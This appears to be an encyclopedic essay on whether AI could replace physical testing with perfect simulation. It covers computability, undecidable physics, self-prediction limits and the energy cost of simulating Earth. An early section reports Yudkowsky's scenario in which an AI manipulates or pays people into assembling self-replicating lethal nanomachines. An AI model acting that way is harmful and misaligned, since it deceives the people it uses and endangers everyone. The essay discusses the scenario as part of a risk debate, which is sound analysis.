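# Whether AI Can Escape Real-World Testing Through Perfect Simulation

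## The claim and the meanings of "perfect simulation"

A simulator is a computer program that computes what a physical system will do from a description of it. Engineers use simulators to try out aircraft, engines and bridges before anyone builds them. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether an AI with a good enough simulator could invent new physical technology at the speed of software, without building prototypes and waiting to see how they fail. One answer is that it could not, because only a perfect simulator of reality would remove the need for real tests, and only a superintelligence could build one. On this view, AI progress in the physical world will be no faster than real testing allows.

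Suppose a new rocket veers off course because its engineers did not allow for fuel sloshing in a partly empty tank. They fit baffles inside the tank and launch again. A simulator could have made the first launch unnecessary only if its model of the tank included moving liquid, which somebody would have had to think of adding. It would also have needed the right starting values, including the true properties of the parts on the launch pad, which may differ from the supplier's figures. The calculation would have had to finish in time to be useful, and the team would have needed good enough reason to trust the result to redesign an expensive machine because of it.

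Fidelity is how closely a simulator's output matches measurements of the real system, and it always refers to a stated quantity. The same program might predict a rocket's path to within metres but get the temperature of its nozzle wrong by hundreds of degrees. Validation is checking a simulator against such measurements. Engineers have therefore usually run some real tests before they trust a simulator, and the dispute is over how many further tests it can replace.

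### Where the argument was made

Much of the dispute goes back to *AGI ruin*, in which the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks) would kill everyone. He illustrated one of them with a scenario in which an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture assembles itself into a microscopic factory, which builds the machinery for "diamondoid bacteria", artificial microbes that copy themselves and can kill their hosts.

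In the scenario, the AI never has to revise its design because a batch of proteins came back wrong. Yudkowsky does not mention a simulator either. He argues that a mind much smarter than a human one could learn from less evidence, and that the theoretical limits on how much less are very generous. Elsewhere in the list, he assumes that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much to serve as training, so any AI that could build it would have to apply what it had learned on cheaper problems. He cites AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, in reply to people who once doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. A commenter on the forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes an older version of the story, which says more explicitly that the superintelligence solves protein structure prediction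 before it orders its proteins.

About a week after Yudkowsky's list appeared, Nikita Sokolsky (2022) answered it in *Contra EY*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He broke the scenario into engineering steps (design the proteins, adapt them to what commercial protein printers can make, design the bacteria, send off the orders) and identified what he called an unstated assumption, that the AGI would complete them without the trial and error that human inventors need. He then used the history of invention to estimate how long the trial and error might take. He did not consider famous fast projects good precedents. Moderna had a first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but it was building on decades of earlier work, which protein nanofactories lack. For inventions that started from very little, he counted 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to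 a mass-manufactured aeroplane, 36 from the first synthesis of mRNA vaccines to one in mass production, and 63 from a proof-of-concept submarine to one that sank a warship.

From this Sokolsky concluded that an AGI would need at least 30 years, however clever it was, because for most of that time it would depend on people to run its experiments. He expected AGI around 2040, which puts the danger at 2070 or later. The 30-year figure rests on a loose analogy with past inventions. As a commenter objected, submarines were delayed partly because nobody was pushing hard to develop them, and other inventions were delayed by a lack of materials. Sokolsky's intervals don't separate years of testing from years in which little happened.

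Sokolsky also addressed the objection that the AGI might perfect its inventions in a simulation. He thought a huge gap remained between predicting simple protein structures and designing nanofactories without experiments, and he later added a short passage rejecting the idea on grounds of computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory a calculation needs. The addition came out of an exchange in the comments that began when one reader called simulation the crux of the whole disagreement. The reader argued that an AGI that can simulate physical systems perfectly has no need of real-world research, but that if its simulations fall below "some (high) threshold fidelity", it needs people to carry out experiments at human speed. The reader was hopeful about the simulations, arguing that physicists already know the relevant laws and that experiments continue only because nobody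 has written good enough software and the computing would cost too much. An AGI with a giant computing centre, the reader thought, might solve both problems in 20 years.

In that comment, the reader started from perfection but shifted one sentence later to a threshold, which can be high and still fall far short of perfect.

Journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, questions whether an AI could far surpass human ability by practising in a simulated world, as chess programs did by playing against themselves. Isaac King, one of Lee's readers, had argued that reality resembles chess because it follows fairly simple deterministic rules, the laws of physics, and differs only in offering many more moves. One could therefore simulate it and train a neural network on the results. Lee replied that a program that wins at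 chess has won the real game, because the physical board doesn't matter, whereas a program that succeeds with a simulated rocket has solved a different and probably easier problem than the real one.

Simulation fails for different reasons in Lee's two main examples. In the first, China's leader wants an AI to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. No computer can simulate millions of soldiers and civilians, and Lee adds that even a powerful enough computer would need to be given the starting conditions, such as how many troops Taiwan has, where they are, and whether its allies have weapons that China does not know about. An AI cannot deduce these from first principles, and nobody can stage practice invasions to collect the data.

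The second example is the rocket. Lee's list of mistakes includes the sloshing fuel, a part that cannot withstand the temperature, and a step left off the pre-launch checklist. The starting conditions can mostly be known, but no one can simulate a rocket atom by atom. Programmers must therefore leave things out, and they need to know how rockets fail to know what they can safely omit. Neither the design nor the simulator is likely to account for a failure that nobody has thought of. Lee suggests that someone who understood the failure well enough to simulate it could probably have avoided it in the prototype.

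The rocket had already come up in the comments under an earlier essay by Lee in Understanding AI. One reader called physical testing "just a handy shortcut" for people without the computing power to simulate everything. Someone, apparently Lee himself, replied that every workable simulator simplifies, and that you can only find out whether the simplifications were the right ones by running the physical test and comparing. The reader answered that records of past tests can do some of this checking, and that engineers working from models get a new skyscraper right the first time, without putting up a few to see which collapse.

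### The three premises

Nobody in these exchanges sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Only a perfect simulator would remove the need for real tests.
2. A perfect simulator is physically possible.
3. If one comes at all, it will come only after superintelligence.

Conclusion: at least until superintelligence arrives, AI progress in the physical world will keep to the pace of real tests.

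The second line is there because people disagree about it, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Real testing is permanent if a perfect simulator is impossible, and lasts until some time after superintelligence if one is possible. Either way, every AI system below superintelligence still needs real testing.

Sokolsky comes closest to asserting that only a perfect simulation would be enough, because he treats it as what an AGI would need to skip its experiments. He finds it unreasonable to assume that an AGI could simulate physical systems both perfectly and efficiently, so he doesn't need a premise about when such a simulator would arrive. His position is stronger than the conclusion above. The AGI he imagines may have an IQ of 500 and outthink all of humanity, which effectively makes it a superintelligence, but it still spends decades on laboratory work.

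Yudkowsky's scenario implies that the first premise is false. If a capable enough mind can get what it needs from data people have already collected, it can skip most tests without a perfect simulator. The reader who called simulation the crux also rejects the first premise. This reader thinks a simulator only has to be above some threshold, and that such a simulator is quite possible.

Lee's position is harder to classify. For simple mechanical jobs, he rejects the demand for perfection. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand then solved a real one (with some significant caveats). Lee remarks that a simulation of this sort "doesn't need to be perfect". For complex tasks, he thinks the difficulty rises very steeply. A reply in the earlier thread, which appears to be his, makes the stronger claim that the physical world is too complicated for tests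 ever to become totally unnecessary. That is close to accepting the first premise and denying the second. On timing, he leans against the argument, since he expects human engineers to build their own simulators with the help of narrow AI (systems made for one kind of task).

The plainest statement of the third premise comes from a commenter on Lee's essay at Understanding AI, who feared, with a smiley, that getting a good world simulator for training an AGI would first require another AGI to gather the data and build it. The premise is stronger, since it involves a perfect simulator and a superintelligence. Another commenter, apparently King, expected a superintelligence to run better simulations than human engineers do but thought it would "certainly still need external data" to inform them.

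"Superintelligence" usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Wilks (2019) quotes a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that refers to "many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The definition leaves open whether physical engineering is one of those domains, which matters for the third premise. If skill at building simulators is part of what makes a system superintelligent, then it is close to true by definition that the best simulators arrive no earlier than superintelligence, and the premise gives almost no information about dates. If the word covers only abstract reasoning and similar abilities, the premise is a forecast that could be wrong.

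### Three meanings of "perfect"

"Perfect" is vague too, and here the consequences are larger. It can stand for at least three different standards.

An exact simulation reproduces the actual future of a particular system in every detail. For a coin that has just been tossed, it gives the coin's whole path through the air and the result. A statistically correct simulation gives the right probabilities of the possible outcomes without predicting which will occur. For the same coin, it gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and either result is consistent with it. An adequate simulation is accurate enough that a decision based on it turns out as it would have after a real test. For example, an engineer deciding whether a footbridge is strong enough for a crowd might use a simulation that puts the breaking load at three times the weight of the heaviest crowd that could fit on it.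 If that figure is off by a tenth in either direction, she would still be right to approve the bridge.

The engineer's program is neither exact nor statistically correct, because it can't predict which rivet will rust first and its estimate of the strength may be biased. Whether a simulator is adequate depends on the decision it is used for. If the client asks her to save steel until the bridge is only 5 per cent stronger than it has to be, a 10 per cent error in the estimate could bring it down. Similarly, a referee who wants to know whether a coin is fair enough to start a match can accept an estimate of 51 per cent. For a gambler betting on the next toss, the correct odds are not enough, and only a simulation that predicts that toss would be adequate.

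The first premise changes with the meaning of "perfect simulation." If it means exact simulation, the premise is that nobody can stop testing rockets until a program can predict the full course of an individual flight. That is more than a test flight provides, since one successful launch doesn't show in detail how the next will go. If it means statistical correctness, the program has to get the probabilities right, including those of rare failures and of failures nobody has listed. It doesn't have to predict the outcome of a particular launch, but Lee's worry about unknown ways of failing applies in full.

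If "perfect" means adequate for the purpose, the premise is almost empty, because only a simulator good enough to replace a test can replace it. The disagreement is then about how accurate the simulator must be for the decision at hand, and how anyone would know it had reached that accuracy without running the test it was meant to replace.

The other two premises change meaning along with the first. An exact simulator of a rocket, let alone of the world, raises different questions from an adequate simulator of a fuel tank, both about whether it is physically possible and about whether it would have to wait for a superintelligence. The argument is valid only if "perfect" means the same thing in every premise. Otherwise, someone could defend the need for perfection with adequate simulators in mind, then use exact ones to show that perfection is remote, and the conclusion would not follow even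 if each step were true.

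## Whether a computer inside the universe can compute the universe

A perfect simulator would be impossible if nature did things that no computer can calculate, however large it is and however long it runs. It might also be impossible because the computer is part of the world it has to predict. Better engineering would not remove either obstacle, so a superintelligence would face both.

### Whether physics is computable

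Computer scientists use the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and never runs out of memory or time, to study what can be computed. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and a laptop would be one if its memory could grow without limit. The Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that such a machine can compute every function people would naturally regard as computable.

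The physical Church-Turing thesis extends this idea from mathematics to nature. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2024) states a version of it in which a Turing machine, given enough information about the present state of a system, could predict the future value of anything we can measure about that system. The physical thesis does not follow from the original one because, as *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) points out, it isn't clear that every physical machine "computes" anything in Turing's sense.

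The support for the thesis is empirical. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) cites the success of computational physics in simulating many systems, and compares the thesis to the ban on perpetual motion, which became a law after a run of failed attempts. Theorists have contrived systems that are uncomputable in some sense. But according to Wolpert, nobody has proposed an experiment in which we would fully specify the starting state of a closed system, measure it later, and find that no computer could have calculated the result.

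In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed a more demanding principle, that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". Wolman (2015) explains in *Simulation Quantization* that "perfectly" here means the computer's outputs have the same distribution as the real system's for the same inputs, so the simulation is statistically correct but not exact.

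Classical physics and the Turing machine do not satisfy Deutsch's principle, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine works in discrete symbols. The exact position of a classical particle may need infinitely many decimal places, but the machine can write only finitely many by any given time. Deutsch's remedy was a quantum computer. Wolman also reports Piccinini's weaker reading of the principle, which says that a computer can approximate any physical process as accurately as anyone wants, and engineers need no more than that.

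The physical thesis would be false if nature could do something no Turing machine can do, which theorists call hypercomputation. The usual example is solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a crystal glowed green when given a program that stops and red when given one that runs for ever. If it were always right, the thesis would be false. But no finite series of trials could prove that it was always right, because an ordinary computer with a stored table of answers can match any finite record. Refuting the thesis would probably require a well-tested physical theory that predicted such crystals.

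Even then, perfect simulation might still be possible. *Hypercomputation* distinguishes a universe in which people could harness the extra computing power from one in which they could not. If they could, engineers would build the crystals into better simulators, and Deutsch's principle might still hold, because it does not specify a Turing machine. Perfect simulation would be in serious doubt only if nature did uncomputable things that nobody could harness.

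All this assumes that someone knows the laws to be computed. For everyday matter, physicists largely do. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) note in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum theories of three of the four forces: electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity, and general relativity, their best theory of it, breaks down at the centres of black holes and at the big bang. They also do not fully understand how the large-scale world emerges from quantum behaviour. Despite these gaps, they can still write down the equations for a fuel tank. The commenter on Sokolsky's post who thought that physicists already know the relevant laws was therefore mostly right. But knowing the equations does not make them practical to solve, and even a calculation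 that would outlast the sun is "computable" in Turing's sense.

### Questions about matter that no algorithm can answer

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest energy level and the next one up. It determines much of how a material behaves at low energies, and it vanishes at phase transitions. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can always determine from a description of the forces in a material whether the material has a gap.

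The proof encodes a computer program in a material. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reviews the steps for a chain of particles in which each interacts only with its neighbours. The forces encode a Turing machine and its input. If the program never halts, the lowest energy of this part of the system stays at 1 or above, however long the chain. If it halts, the lowest energy falls without limit as the chain grows.

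The construction then adds two components. The first has a single state at zero energy and no others below 1, so it has a gap. The second has no gap, because its energy levels merge into a continuous band when the chain is infinitely long. If the program runs for ever, the first component sets the system's low-energy behaviour, so the system has a gap. If the program halts, the second component's energy falls below the first's, so the system has no gap. An algorithm that could always determine whether a system has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

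The difficulty arises only because the chain is infinitely long. The gap of a finite chain is the difference between two eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a computer can calculate to any accuracy. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that, in the infinite case, an algorithm can produce upper bounds that converge to the true gap, but no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that do. There is also no general way to calculate how fast the upper bounds converge. In the paper's construction, the gap is either zero or at least 4, and someone whose upper bound has stayed at 4.1 for a year can't be sure that it won't later fall towards zero.

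Wolpert remarks that undecidable properties like those of an infinite chain can't be measured, so they don't contradict the physical Church-Turing thesis. Experimenters can only measure finite samples with instruments of limited precision, and the theorem doesn't make those readings uncomputable.

It does give people who simulate materials a reason for caution, because a calculation on a small sample can be a bad guide to a larger one. A program can run for a very long time before it halts, and a chain too short to contain the whole run may show no sign that the gap will close. A measurement on the same small sample would mislead in the same way, so real tests have no advantage over simulated ones here.

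### From unprovable truths to an unsimulable universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from results of this kind. They argue that the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer, is logically impossible because no algorithm could reproduce everything in nature. If they are right, nobody can build an exact simulator of the universe either.

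Faizal and his co-authors begin by supposing that physicists have found a theory of quantum gravity and written it as a formal system, meaning a finite set of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving consequences, with space and time among those consequences. They assume the system is consistent and rich enough to express arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then applies, so some true statements in the system's language cannot be proved from its axioms. The logic so far is standard, but the theory is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a fully consistent theory of quantum gravity.

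Faizal and colleagues also use a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, but they overstate it. The complexity of a statement, in Chaitin's sense, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. They claim that every statement above a certain complexity is undecidable, which can't be right. If *n* is a random number a million digits long, no short program prints the statement "*n* = *n*", but anyone can prove it in a line. As Wolpert describes it, Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that any particular sequence has a complexity above a quite small value.

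The argument's next step, from arithmetic to physics, is its weakest. The true statements in the paper's formal set-up are about the natural numbers. The paper asserts that the unprovable ones correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, but does not derive any such correspondence. It also cites undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap problem, but that problem concerns infinite systems, and no observation depends on settling it.

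Finally, they add to the theory a "truth predicate", which no algorithm can generate and which certifies the truths that the axioms miss, and they propose that nature contains it. They cite J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can grasp truths beyond the reach of any formal system. Philosophers and logicians have disputed that argument for decades. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave out the truth predicate and be incomplete. This conclusion follows only because the predicate is non-algorithmic by definition, and they still needed to show that nature contains such a thing.

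Evan Redden (2025) replied that December in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal research project. Redden objects that the argument confuses what one can prove about a system with what one can run. The example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. The game can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet anyone can work out the next generation of any pattern with a pencil, without first answering that question.

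The Game of Life is a counterexample to the step from "some truths are unprovable" to "no program can run it", and one counterexample is enough to refute that step. It does not show that our universe also moves from state to state by a computable rule. Redden argues that anyone who denies that it does should produce evidence of hypercomputation. This seems fair, but Redden also writes that no proposed hypercomputer has been shown to be realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis", which assumes the physical thesis in order to defend it. After this exchange, the physical thesis is still well supported but unproved.

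Even if Faizal and his colleagues were right, the rocket engineer could probably keep using simulations. Most of the facts they say cannot be computed concern black holes and scales far smaller than an atom. They also suggest that no algorithm can describe the collapse of a quantum state, when a measurement yields one definite result. That claim is more relevant to laboratory experiments, but a statistically correct simulation needs only the probabilities of the results. For ordinary systems, the probabilities given by quantum mechanics are computable and agree very well with experiment.

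### A computer that has to predict itself

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could know the future as well as the past. He did not say whether this intellect was part of the universe. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) worked out what changes if it is a physical object inside the universe it predicts.

He starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe that obey its laws. In each history *u*, a device has a setup *X*(*u*), which covers its programming and the yes-or-no question it is asked, and a conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Any physical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, is also a function of the history. The device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "Is this the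 value?" in every history containing that setup. This definition is generous because a device that is right by accident still meets it.

Suppose someone asks the device, "Will your next answer be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no", so it should have said "yes". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a two-line proof of this. A correct answer would require *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), where *Y*(*u*) is the device's own conclusion, and this is false for both +1 and −1. So for every device there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot reliably answer.

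The same contradiction arises with a question about the state of the world, so it is not just a trick of language. Suppose the device must answer at eleven o'clock, and let *H* be the set of all states that the laws of physics would produce at noon from states in which the device's display reads "yes" at eleven. At ten, someone asks the device whether the universe will be outside *H* at noon. In a deterministic universe where different states never merge, it will be outside *H* exactly if the display reads "no" at eleven, so whatever the device displays is wrong. A faster computer, an earlier start or even hypercomputation would not help. Wolpert notes that the device fails even if someone has loaded the correct answer into it beforehand.

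Laplace could build a second device to answer the question the first cannot, because for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it. But two devices that people can set up independently cannot each infer the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is answering "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* answering "yes". If both are right, Bob's answer matches Alice's and Alice's is the opposite of Bob's, which is impossible. Adding a supervisor to pick the right device for each question does not help, because the supervisor and devices together count as one device, which has its own unanswerable question.

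How much this matters for simulators depends on which questions people want answered. The theorem guarantees one failure per device, but that failure may be of no practical interest. In Wolpert's example of a successful prediction, a device predicts at eleven whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy at noon. A fuel tank's behavior under pressure, like the weather over Greenwich, doesn't depend on what a computer displayed beforehand.

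An engineer who learns from a simulation that a tank will burst will strengthen it, and then it won't burst. The redesign doesn't make the simulator's answer false, because that answer was about the original design. A predictor can even allow for the effect of its own predictions, as Wolpert points out with reference to adaptive control theory, the mathematics of controllers that adjust themselves as they operate. The problem arises when something in the world responds by doing the opposite of whatever the device predicts. Fuel tanks don't do this, but an enemy general with a copy of the forecast might, which is another difficulty for Lee's example of the invasion of Taiwan.

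### A computer that simulates itself, late

Wolpert's 2024 paper proves that a computer can simulate a universe that contains it, assuming that the universe evolves in a computable way and contains a universal computer. The simulation has to include the computer, which is running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on without end, but this regress does not make the simulation impossible.

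The proof uses Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Roughly, the theorem allows a programmer to write a program as though it already had a copy of its own finished text, and guarantees that such a program exists. Let *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of the whole universe at time *t*, if the computer starts with program *n* and everything else starts in state *w*. Kleene's theorem supplies a program *n*\* which, given *w*, computes *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*). Its output is the state of everything at time *t*, including the computer running *n*\*. The program uses its own finite text and the laws of physics to calculate what a machine loaded with that text will be doing at time *t*, so it doesn't need to contain an infinite series of nested copies of itself.

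One of Wolpert's examples helps explain this. A laptop records the initial state of the outside world, and its owner then seals it off. Until time *t*, it only counts clock ticks. Its own state at *t* is easy to work out because it consists of the original record and a counter reading *t*. After *t*, the laptop calculates the outside world's state at *t* and adds the result to its memory, which then holds a full description of the universe at *t*. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. A worse form is to wait until *t*, observe the world and record its state, which satisfies his basic definition of simulation but is really measurement. He rules that out by requiring the computer to be shielded from its surroundings.

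A computer that simulates the whole universe, itself included, always finishes after the moment it describes, however fast its clock runs. Suppose it had finished describing the universe at time *t* by time *t*. Because it stops and keeps its output, its memory at *t* would hold that complete description. The description would have to cover both the memory's own contents and the rest of the universe, and under Wolpert's way of encoding states, that is always longer than the contents alone. So the computer cannot have finished by *t*. For example, if its clock ticks once a day, a computer that simulates the universe as it will be tomorrow will finish the day after tomorrow at the earliest.

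Self-simulation does not conflict with the existence of a question that no device can answer about itself, because the self-simulating computer reports what it was doing at some point before it finished and never has to report its own final output.

Wolpert's result is purely mathematical. His computer needs the complete starting state of its surroundings and a memory that can always expand, and he does not ask whether our laws of physics allow such a machine. "Universe" in his proof can also mean a simplified description of part of a universe, such as a sealed laboratory. The delay would therefore also apply to a full simulation of a single room that includes the computer running it.

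Simulations usually don't include the computer that runs them. A simulator of a fuel tank can leave itself out, and then the proof doesn't rule out predicting the tank's behavior before it happens. Weather computers slightly warm the atmosphere they forecast, but forecasters can ignore that heat because it doesn't affect the forecast at the accuracy they need. How far ahead such a simulator can run depends on the memory, energy and time it uses.

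A simulator of everything, including itself, could never deliver its full results early enough to replace a test. Wolpert's proof depends on the length of a description, so neither a cleverer programmer nor a superintelligence could get around it. For a simulator of only one machine, the physical Church-Turing thesis matters most, and the evidence for it so far suggests that such a simulator is possible in principle.

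## What an exact simulation costs in memory, energy and time

A calculation that a computer could finish in principle may need more memory than anyone could build, or more time than anyone could wait. Physics limits how much a computer can store, how fast it can run and how little energy it can use, and a superintelligence could not overcome those limits. For most engineering problems, exact simulation becomes impractical long before it reaches them, because the amount of information to track grows so quickly with the size of the system.

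### Physical limits on any computer

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information an object can hold. Let *E* be the object's total energy, counting its mass as energy through *E* = *mc*², and let *R* be the radius of the smallest sphere that fits around it. The object can hold at most

*I* = 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a solid one-kilogram ball of aluminium, this comes to about 10⁴² bits.

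Rolf Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases a bit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the computer's memory into one. The memory loses entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. The computer must therefore give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each erased bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a colder computer can give off less.

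Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer. Each step of a calculation moves a physical system into a distinguishable new state, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change. More energy makes the minimum time shorter, so a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E* / (πħ) operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay about how small a computer could simulate our universe, gives the laptop's memory as about 10³¹ bits. The formula gives it a speed of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, compared with roughly 10¹⁸ for an exascale supercomputer, the largest kind in use. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total speed, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

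### What it would take to simulate the Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) used these limits to ask whether our world could be a program running in a universe like ours. His calculation also gives an estimate of the resources an exact simulator of the Earth would need.

The Earth's mass is equivalent to about 5 × 10⁴¹ joules and its radius is 6,370 kilometres, so by Bekenstein's formula it can contain at most 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits. Vazza multiplies this number by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space. The total is about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, as much as converting some 140,000 suns entirely into energy would release. That energy only loads the starting state, and by his reckoning every time step needs about as much again.

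That simulation would follow events down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than any experiment can reach. Vazza therefore also considered a coarser Earth that only has to agree with experiments already done. For the planet's interior, the most demanding of these detect neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through it. The most energetic of these neutrinos have a wavelength of about 10⁻²³ metres, which he takes as the resolution. He reduces the Bekenstein figure by the ratio of the squares of the two lengths and gets 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Loading them would take 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules, about as much as the sun gives off in two minutes.

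At a resolution of 10⁻²³ metres, a very advanced civilisation could store the data, but the simulation would run far too slowly. Light crosses that distance in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so one simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza considers the densest computer physics allows, a black hole just large enough to hold the data, with a radius of about a nanometre. It could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on each bit. Even with only one operation per bit per step, a simulated second would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds it calculates equal 1.3 million years.) Vazza also tries time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. A simulated second could still take around three hours.

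The memory figure for the full-resolution Earth is open to challenge because Bekenstein's formula gives the most information that anything of the Earth's size and mass could hold, and ordinary rock holds far less. *Simulation Inferences* cites an estimate, made for biological matter, that 24.5 bits per atom are enough to describe how the atoms are arranged. At that rate, a simulation of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms that ignored anything smaller would need about 3 × 10⁵¹ bits, fewer than the maximum by a factor of more than 10²³. Vazza accepts that the bound is a maximum, and he mentions his own earlier finding that some 10¹⁶ bits capture the large-scale pattern of galaxies. But he thinks it implausible that an error-free simulation covering every scale could need several orders of magnitude less memory than the bound, and he offers no calculation to support this.

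Vazza's figure of 10⁵¹ bits for the coarse Earth is also doubtful, but for a different reason. It depends on his own extrapolation of the holographic principle to the wavelength of a neutrino. The principle is the idea that the information in a region grows with its surface area and not its volume. A three-dimensional grid with a spacing of 10⁻²³ metres would have about 6 × 10⁸⁹ cells inside the Earth, so storing even one bit per cell would take far more than 10⁵¹ bits.

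Vazza's energy figures assume that the computer erases bits, but it doesn't have to do so at every step. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each operation backwards, so it can avoid the minimum energy use that Landauer's principle sets for erasure. Vazza acknowledges this in a footnote but replies that some logical operations, such as AND, merge several inputs into one output, and that error correction merges many faulty states into one correct state. The point about AND is weak, because a computer can keep the inputs alongside the output, using more memory instead of releasing heat. Error correction does require erasure, but the energy it uses depends on how often errors occur, and a reliable enough machine would need much less than Vazza estimates.

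Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. Their essay about the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, accepts that Vazza's conclusions are probably right but says that he refutes a more demanding hypothesis than Bostrom's. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible. His simulators would only have to stop the simulated people from noticing anything wrong, so they could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in small details when somebody looked. Vazza answers in his conclusion, without working it out, that a world shared by many people has to be consistent, and that once they do physical experiments, the resources needed quickly climb back towards those needed for a whole planet. Edge and Brown call this an assertion.

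Their objection is a good one as far as Bostrom's hypothesis goes, but it is less useful to someone who wants to stop testing rockets. A simulation that only has to convince its inhabitants can produce an invented but plausible result for a test of a new alloy, whereas an engineer needs the result the real alloy would give. Bostrom made an exception for devices built to exploit microscopic effects, since their builders can check whether they work. The engineer can still save a great deal of computation by leaving out whatever does not affect the test.

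*Simulation Inferences* uses emulators, programs that imitate old games consoles, as a small-scale example of how much computing power extra detail requires. An early emulator of one Nintendo console ran on a 25-megahertz processor but was somewhat inaccurate and needed modified games. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 megahertz. An emulator of the 1972 game *Pong* simulates individual transistors, and on a 3,000-megahertz processor it manages at most ten frames a second. Some shortcuts keep a simulation exact. A program called Hashlife speeds up Conway's Game of Life enormously by storing patterns that recur, though this depends on there being patterns to reuse.

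### Why quantum states outgrow any memory

Atoms and electrons obey quantum mechanics, and an exact description of their joint state is much longer than a list of their positions. If *n* particles each have two possible states, such as spin up and spin down, they have 2ⁿ combinations together, and each extra particle doubles that number. Their quantum state assigns every combination a complex number, called an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the particles in that combination.

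For 50 particles, the list has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which fill 18 petabytes at the usual 16 bytes each. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) describes the first simulation of a general-purpose quantum computer with 50 qubits, the two-state systems such a machine computes with. The simulation ran on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. One of its processors can hold the amplitudes of 33 qubits. Using 16,384 processors adds only 14 more, because 16,384 is 2¹⁴. The team fitted the last three by storing each amplitude in 2 bytes. This generally loses precision, but it did not in their benchmark calculations. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, of the exact simulators it compares, only the Jülich program has gone beyond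 42 qubits.

For 300 particles, far fewer than the number of electrons in a speck of dust, the list of amplitudes has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. *Simulation Inferences* puts the number of particles in the observable universe at roughly 10⁸⁶, so each particle would have to store about 20,000 of them.

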